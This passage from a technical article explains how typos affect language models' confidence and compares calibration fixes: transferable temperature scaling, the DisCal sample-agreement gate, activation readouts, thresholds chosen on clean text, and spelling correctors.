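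The larger MANTa compared less well with its subword rival than the small one in the table did. It scored 80.3% on GLUE, four points below the base-size T5, although the two models were not trained identically. Bolmo's largest loss is in mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of its remaining gap to the extra training, since continuing to train Olmo 3 on the same data also lowered its scores. A developer who converts a model would still have to accept that loss or find a less damaging way to train.

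Among 1-billion-parameter models, Bolmo averaged 58.2% on a set of mostly general tasks, close to the 58.3% of the subword model it came from. BLT scored 58.5%, and two versions of H-Net scored 52.5% and 53.2%. These models were trained on different data, and BLT has about three times as many parameters as Bolmo when its vectors for runs of bytes are included, so the scores do not show which design is best.

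### Confidence in models that read bytes

A model can be more accurate on noisy text without being better calibrated. With 10% of characters deleted, BLT answered 58.2% of the HellaSwag questions correctly and Llama 3 answered 53.8%. If both had an average confidence of 0.75, BLT would be overconfident by 0.17 and Llama 3 by 0.21. But if BLT's average confidence were 0.80 and Llama 3's were still 0.75, BLT would be overconfident by 0.22, slightly more than Llama 3. The noise experiments with CANINE, MANTa, BLT and the TokSuite models report accuracy or similarity scores, which don't show whether the more accurate model is also better calibrated.

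Byte-level models could plausibly be better or worse calibrated on noisy text than subword models. A byte-level model has the exact spelling, so it could learn to lower its confidence when a text contains more damage. But "retrun" is also closer to "return" for such a model, so it may treat the text as undamaged, which is harmful only if it has identified the wrong word. In a subword model, typos produce unusual pieces, which might spread the probabilities over more answers and so reduce overconfidence.

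The first stage of Bolmo's conversion from Olmo 3 trains the byte decoder to match the original model's probabilities. A perfect match would give Bolmo the same calibration as Olmo 3 on the same text, including any overconfidence on typos. The second stage can improve or worsen calibration, because it trains the whole model to predict the next byte without reference to Olmo 3.

The geometric mean of token probabilities can be a misleading way to compare the confidence of byte-level and subword models, because they split the same answer into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models each give the answer "Mozart" a probability of 0.5. If a subword model writes the name as one token, its geometric mean is 0.5. A byte-level model writes six bytes, and if it gives "M" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five a probability of 1, its geometric mean is 0.89. The byte-level model would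 therefore look far more confident. Comparing the probability of the whole answer avoids this problem.

Agreement among samples may not be comparable between models either. Minixhofer and colleagues had Bolmo and Olmo 3 each generate several programs for every task in HumanEval, a coding test, using the same sampling settings. Bolmo was less likely than Olmo 3 to solve a task in one attempt (40.6% versus 49.0%) but more likely to solve it at least once in 16 attempts (74.7% versus 71.1%). The researchers interpret this as a sign that Bolmo's outputs vary more, though they caution that other sampling settings might change the result. If Bolmo's answers to questions also vary more, they would agree less often, and Bolmo would seem less confident by this measure.

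The TokSuite models are practical for comparing calibration because Altıntaş and colleagues have released both the models and the questions. Researchers could divide the probability of each complete answer option by the total for all the options, which would give a confidence that does not depend on how many tokens the answer contains. The 40 basic questions per language are too few for a reliable ECE, so the comparison would need a larger set of multiple-choice questions with the same kinds of errors.

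## Calibrating confidence on noisy examples

Synthetic typos can also help a developer who doesn't want to retrain the model. A program adds typos to held-out labelled examples, the model answers them, and the developer compares its confidence with how often it was right. The developer then adjusts either the confidence scores or the threshold above which the system acts alone. The model's answers stay the same, so accuracy on clean text cannot fall, but its calibration on clean text can get worse.

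The simplest method is to fit the temperature on corrupted examples instead of clean ones. Yadav and colleagues did this for the diffusion model LLaDA with 200 labelled GSM8K problems, and ECE on other noisy problems fell from 0.610 to 0.133. AUROC stayed at 0.575 because the temperature did not change how the answers ranked by confidence. A temperature high enough for badly damaged text makes a model underconfident on clean text, so a service that receives both needs to adjust the temperature to the amount of noise.

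### Raising the temperature with the noise

Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023 and called it transferable temperature scaling. It starts from the temperature fitted on clean text and multiplies it by one plus a measured shift *d*:

$$T_{\text{noisy}} = (1+d)\,T_{\text{clean}}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{H(\text{noisy}_i) - H(\text{clean}_i)}{H(\text{clean}_i)}$$

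*H* is the entropy of the model's label probabilities for a text. If typos raise *H* by 50% on average, *d* is 0.5, and a temperature of 1.2 for clean text becomes 1.8 for noisy text. The noisy texts don't need labels. A second version replaces entropy with a statistical distance between the model's outputs on clean and noisy text.

The researchers tested both versions on BERT and RoBERTa with three classification tasks, four types of noise and five noise levels. The table gives averages over all of these. Ensemble temperature scaling, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, blends the probabilities from three temperatures.

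| Method | Average ECE | Average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1485 | 1 |
| Temperature fitted on clean text | 0.1174 | 1.39 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.0959 | 1.58 |
| Transferable scaling, output distance | 0.0758 | 1.83 |
| Transferable scaling, entropy | 0.0464 | 2.84 |

The entropy version removed more than two thirds of the calibration error on average across four types of noise, but that average probably overstates how well it works on typos. Only one type consists of character errors. The other three replace, insert, delete or reorder whole words, and the researchers found two of them easier to correct than character noise. At the mildest noise level, the method did about as well as ensemble scaling.

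The formula also compares each noisy text with its clean original. A developer who adds the typos has both versions, but a live service has only what the user typed. The service could compare the average entropy of recent messages with that of an older clean set, but a change of topic might also raise entropy.

The method needs a batch of text to measure the shift, and it applies the same temperature to every text in the batch. For BERT on the emotion task, that temperature averaged 2.69. With two labels, this would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.75, which would be far too low for most clean messages in a mixed batch.

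The method can only amplify uncertainty that the model already shows. BERT's confidence fell on misspelled tweets, but DeepSeek-7B's barely changed on noisy maths problems, so its measured shift would probably be small and the adjusted temperature would leave most of the overconfidence in place.

### Comparing five answers

DisCal gets a stronger signal by asking the model the same question several times. Zhang and colleagues designed it for maths problems with typos, and it works in four steps:

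1. The model solves the misspelled problem five times, with some randomness. The user gets the first answer.
2. A program measures how much the five answers agree. *S* is the share of the most common answer, and *H* is the entropy of the answers. If three answers agree, *S* is 0.6. *H* is then 0.67 if the other two match each other and 0.95 if they don't.
3. The program also calculates *C*, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the first answer's final result.
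4. It multiplies *C* by a "gate" between 0 and 1, which is lower when the answers disagree:

$$\hat{C} = C \cdot \sigma(w_H H + w_S S + b)$$

The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate has three learned parameters, *w*_H, *w*_S and *b*. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to DeepSeek-7B's answers to GSM8K training problems in which 30% of the non-number words contained a typo. The training loss combines the squared difference between confidence and outcome, a penalty when wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones, and the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each of ten bins. Fitting takes seconds once the model's answers have been generated.

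The learned values are about −3.11 for *w*_H, 1.21 for *w*_S and 0.90 for *b*. Five answers can split in only seven ways, so these values determine every possible gate:

| How the five answers split | Gate |
|---|---|
| All five agree | 0.89 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.58 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.39 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 0.21 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 0.13 |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.06 |
| All different | 0.02 |

In the dice problem with real typing errors, where the answers split 3 to 2, DisCal lowered the confidence from 0.9995 to 0.385.

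These gates have two drawbacks. Confidence can never exceed 0.89, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 would send every answer to a person. On noisy AIME problems, DeepSeek-7B's most confident answers were right 91% to 94% of the time, so the limit makes the model slightly underconfident on those answers. The gate also doesn't depend on which answer the user received. When the answers split 4 to 1, it is 0.58 whether the user received the majority answer or the other one.

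DisCal nevertheless had much lower calibration error than the other methods. The table gives ECE with 30% of the non-number words misspelled, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | SVAMP (easy) | GSM8K | AIME (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.219 | 0.300 | 0.453 |
| Entropy averaged over all tokens | 0.108 | 0.189 | 0.267 |
| Self-critique | 0.176 | 0.260 | 0.280 |
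| Agreement among five samples | 0.099 | 0.144 | 0.294 |
| DisCal with weights set by hand | 0.149 | 0.120 | 0.114 |
| DisCal with trained weights | 0.061 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

The trained version (DisCal) had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set. The exception was GLM-Z1-9B on GSM8K, where token entropy had an ECE of 0.065 and DisCal 0.071. The paper reports an ECE reduction of "up to 39.21%", but this figure is in percentage points. For DeepSeek-7B on AIME, ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.080, a drop of 39.2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 83%.

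Part of the improvement on hard problems probably comes from lowering confidence everywhere. With the weights set by hand, confidence cannot exceed 0.73. That version did well on AIME, where the models were often wrong, but did worse than plain agreement on the easy SVAMP problems, a weakness that training the weights fixed.

The same three numbers also worked for models and problems that were not used in the fitting. On AIME, they reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.771 to 0.063. DisCal also worked when different types of typo appeared in the same problem, reducing the ECE of DeepSeek-7B from 0.397 to 0.083. But the same program made the typos for fitting and testing, and the only evidence on real typing errors is the dice problem.

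To find out which signals matter, the researchers removed them one at a time for Skywork-7B.

| Version | ECE, GSM8K | ECE, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Without entropy of the answers | 0.195 | 0.303 |
| Without the share of the most common answer | 0.186 | 0.154 |
| Without token probabilities | 0.117 | 0.109 |

Entropy matters most, especially on AIME. The version without token probabilities still had a lower ECE than plain agreement, which had ECEs of 0.149 and 0.342 for this model. Developers could therefore use that version with commercial models that return only text.

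DisCal's main drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to write five full solutions instead of one. ECE on validation problems dropped sharply between one and five samples and improved little after that. DisCal may also worsen calibration on clean problems, which the study did not measure. If the model gives the same answer five times to a clean problem and such answers are right 97% of the time, DisCal is underconfident by at least 0.08.

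### Reading confidence from the activations

A trained readout avoids the extra samples by estimating correctness from the model's internal activations. Yadav and colleagues averaged LLaDA's activations at one layer over the tokens of the answer. Without changing the model, they then used 200 labelled noisy problems to fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier, that predicts from this average whether the answer is right.

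The table compares the readout with other methods on 400 different GSM8K problems with swapped characters. In consistency training, the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA to give the same probabilities on a noisy problem as the original model gives on the clean version.

| Method | Answers generated | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37.2% | 0.610 | 0.575 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 37.2% | 0.133 | 0.575 |
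| Readout | 1 | 37.2% | 0.123 | 0.665 |
| Consistency training | 1 | 40.5% | 0.581 | 0.637 |
| Consistency training and readout | 1 | 40.5% | 0.120 | 0.688 |
| Agreement with one extra sample | 2 | 37.2% | 0.394 | 0.711 |
| Agreement with ten extra samples | 11 | 37.2% | 0.117 | 0.842 |

The readout lowered ECE about as much as temperature scaling and ranked the answers better. If a system kept only the more confident half of the answers, the readout would reduce the share that were wrong from 57.5% to 49.5%. A single extra sample gave a better ranking but doubled the amount of generation and left ECE much higher.

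The readout's score depends on the answer, not only on whether the question is corrupted. The researchers also used their detector of corrupted prompts as a confidence score. Its ECE was 0.012, the lowest of any method, but its AUROC was only 0.533. Every problem in the test contained noise, so the detector could identify the noise without separating right answers from wrong ones.

The closest available evidence on how noise training affects calibration on misspelled text comes from consistency training, which raised LLaDA's accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered its ECE by 2.9. If LLaDA was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence stayed at about 0.98. A second version also trained on the correct answers and penalised high confidence where the model was wrong on damaged text. It raised accuracy to 43.0% and lowered ECE to 0.554, which again implies an average confidence of about 0.98.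 Under the same assumption, the model solved more noisy problems in both cases without becoming less confident.

This still doesn't directly test ordinary noise training. The researchers fine-tuned on only 200 problems and had no comparison model trained on clean problems alone. Consistency training also pushes the model to be as confident on noisy text as on clean text, where LLaDA was already badly overconfident.

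The readout improved AUROC on only 5 of 11 benchmarks and lowered it by 0.070 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. A readout fitted on swapped letters also worked on keyboard slips and inserted letters, but each new task needed its own fit. When the researchers repeated the GSM8K experiment with four sets of random typos, the readout helped on three. It also helped outside diffusion models, reducing LLaMA-3-8B's ECE on noisy problems from 0.576 to 0.091. But it needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services rarely provide.

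### Thresholds chosen on clean text

A developer can also leave the confidence scores unchanged and choose a threshold at which, for example, 95% of accepted answers are right. In an audit published in October 2026, Brom tested whether such thresholds still work when users make typing errors.

He chose thresholds on many random samples of clean commands to a voice assistant. Each threshold included a safety margin that made the accuracy of accepted answers very likely to exceed 95%. He then applied the thresholds to commands with the same mixture of noise as in his training experiment, including typos in 10% of words. The last column shows how often accuracy among accepted noisy commands fell below 95%.

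| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Thresholds that failed on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 97% |
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 75% |

Almost none of these thresholds failed on clean commands. But across 12 combinations of language and noise, the guarantee failed in 11 for the fine-tuned open model and in 9 for Jev, the commercial model.

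Jev failed more often in English even though it was more accurate there. It got more than 95% of clean English commands right, so the thresholds accepted over 99% of them. This left few doubtful answers for people to review, and noise pushed the accuracy of the accepted answers just below 95%. The Portuguese thresholds had to be stricter from the start.

Suppose a system guarantees 95% accuracy on the messages it accepts without human review. It accepts 900 of 1,000 clean messages and gets 870 of them right, or 96.7%. If typos cause 30 more errors among the same 900 messages, accuracy falls to 93.3%. Only 16 added errors would be enough to break the guarantee. It breaks because the model's confidence stays high on too many of the new errors. If confidence on those messages fell below the threshold, people would review them and the guarantee could survive.

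A guarantee can therefore break even when overall accuracy and ECE seem almost unchanged. On news headlines, typos changed Jev's accuracy by only half a point, which could be chance, yet a fifth of the thresholds for 95% accuracy failed. Delaunay measured small rises in ECE for similar models, but these do not rule out such failures, because ECE averages over all answers and the guarantee covers only the accepted ones. On a set of Portuguese news articles labelled real or fake, however, typos hardly affected the fine-tuned model, and its guarantee held.

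A typo can also change a prediction that the model made with high confidence. The answers that Brom changed with deliberately chosen typos had a median probability of 0.9999 before the typos were added. For example, the fine-tuned model recognised "open temperature" as a weather query with a probability of 0.9993, but classified "open temprature", which is missing one letter, as a request to play music.

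Brom advises choosing the threshold on examples that resemble the real traffic, including its noise. Synthetic typos make such examples easy to produce, but the developer still needs enough of them. Under Brom's rule, a guarantee of 95% requires at least 58 accepted examples with no errors, and a guarantee of 99% requires at least 298. The threshold also needs a safety margin. In 147 of 190 tests where the type of text did not change, thresholds that only just reached the target on the calibration sample failed too often.

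Brom tested new thresholds after other changes, but not thresholds chosen on misspelled text. When new topics appeared in a stream of messages, accuracy among accepted answers was below 95% in 94% of the later blocks of 500 messages. Choosing a new threshold for every block reduced that share to 37%, but required people to label about 300 of every 1,000 messages.

### Correcting the spelling first

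Another option is to run a spelling corrector before the model. This leaves the model unchanged, and in tests by Jones and colleagues it protected BERT from deliberate typos better than noise training did. But it can hurt calibration, because the corrector also removes the signs that the text was noisy. If it changes a misspelled "now" to "not", the model receives a normal sentence, with nothing in it to lower the model's confidence. A language model may not be a reliable corrector either. When Yadav and colleagues asked LLaDA to rewrite the noisy problems it had got wrong, its versions contained only 74% of the original numbers. A developer who uses a corrector should therefore fit the temperature or threshold on corrected text, so that the fit accounts for the corrector's mistakes.

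### Combining calibration with noise training

Noise training can correct wrong answers, which none of the calibration methods here can do. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 noisy messages right, perfect calibration still leaves 200 wrong answers, though better confidence estimates help the system send more of them to a person. For LLaDA, calibration reduced ECE far more than training did, but only training raised accuracy.

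Noise training requires access to the model's weights and can reduce accuracy on clean text, but the trained model runs as fast as before. Temperature scaling and new thresholds take little compute to fit, but they send more messages to people when the model is often wrong. DisCal requires four extra solutions for every question.

All of these defences depend on how well the synthetic typos match future errors. A fixed temperature or threshold is right only for the mix of clean and noisy text used to fit it. Transferable scaling can adapt when the amount of noise changes, but only if the model's entropy rises with the noise. DisCal can react to an unfamiliar typo in a single problem if the model's five answers disagree. It won't detect a typo that changes 15 to 16 if the model gives the same answer to the altered problem all five times.

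Developers can combine the approaches by training on noise first and calibrating afterwards. Training changes the model's confidence, so a temperature or threshold set beforehand may no longer fit. The calibration examples should be new, since the model may have memorised the ones it trained on. They should also contain about the same proportion of clean text as real traffic, or the system will send too many clean messages to people. For LLaDA, adding the readout after consistency training lowered ECE from 0.581 to 0.120 and kept the accuracy gain.

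Noise training can also reduce the number of reviews needed to guarantee a given accuracy. Suppose Brom's classifier misclassified half of the noisy Portuguese commands it sends to people. Without noise training, its accuracy is 93.0%, and people would have to review about 45 of every 1,000 commands to reach 95% accuracy on the rest. With noise training, its accuracy is 94.6%, and they would have to review only about 9.
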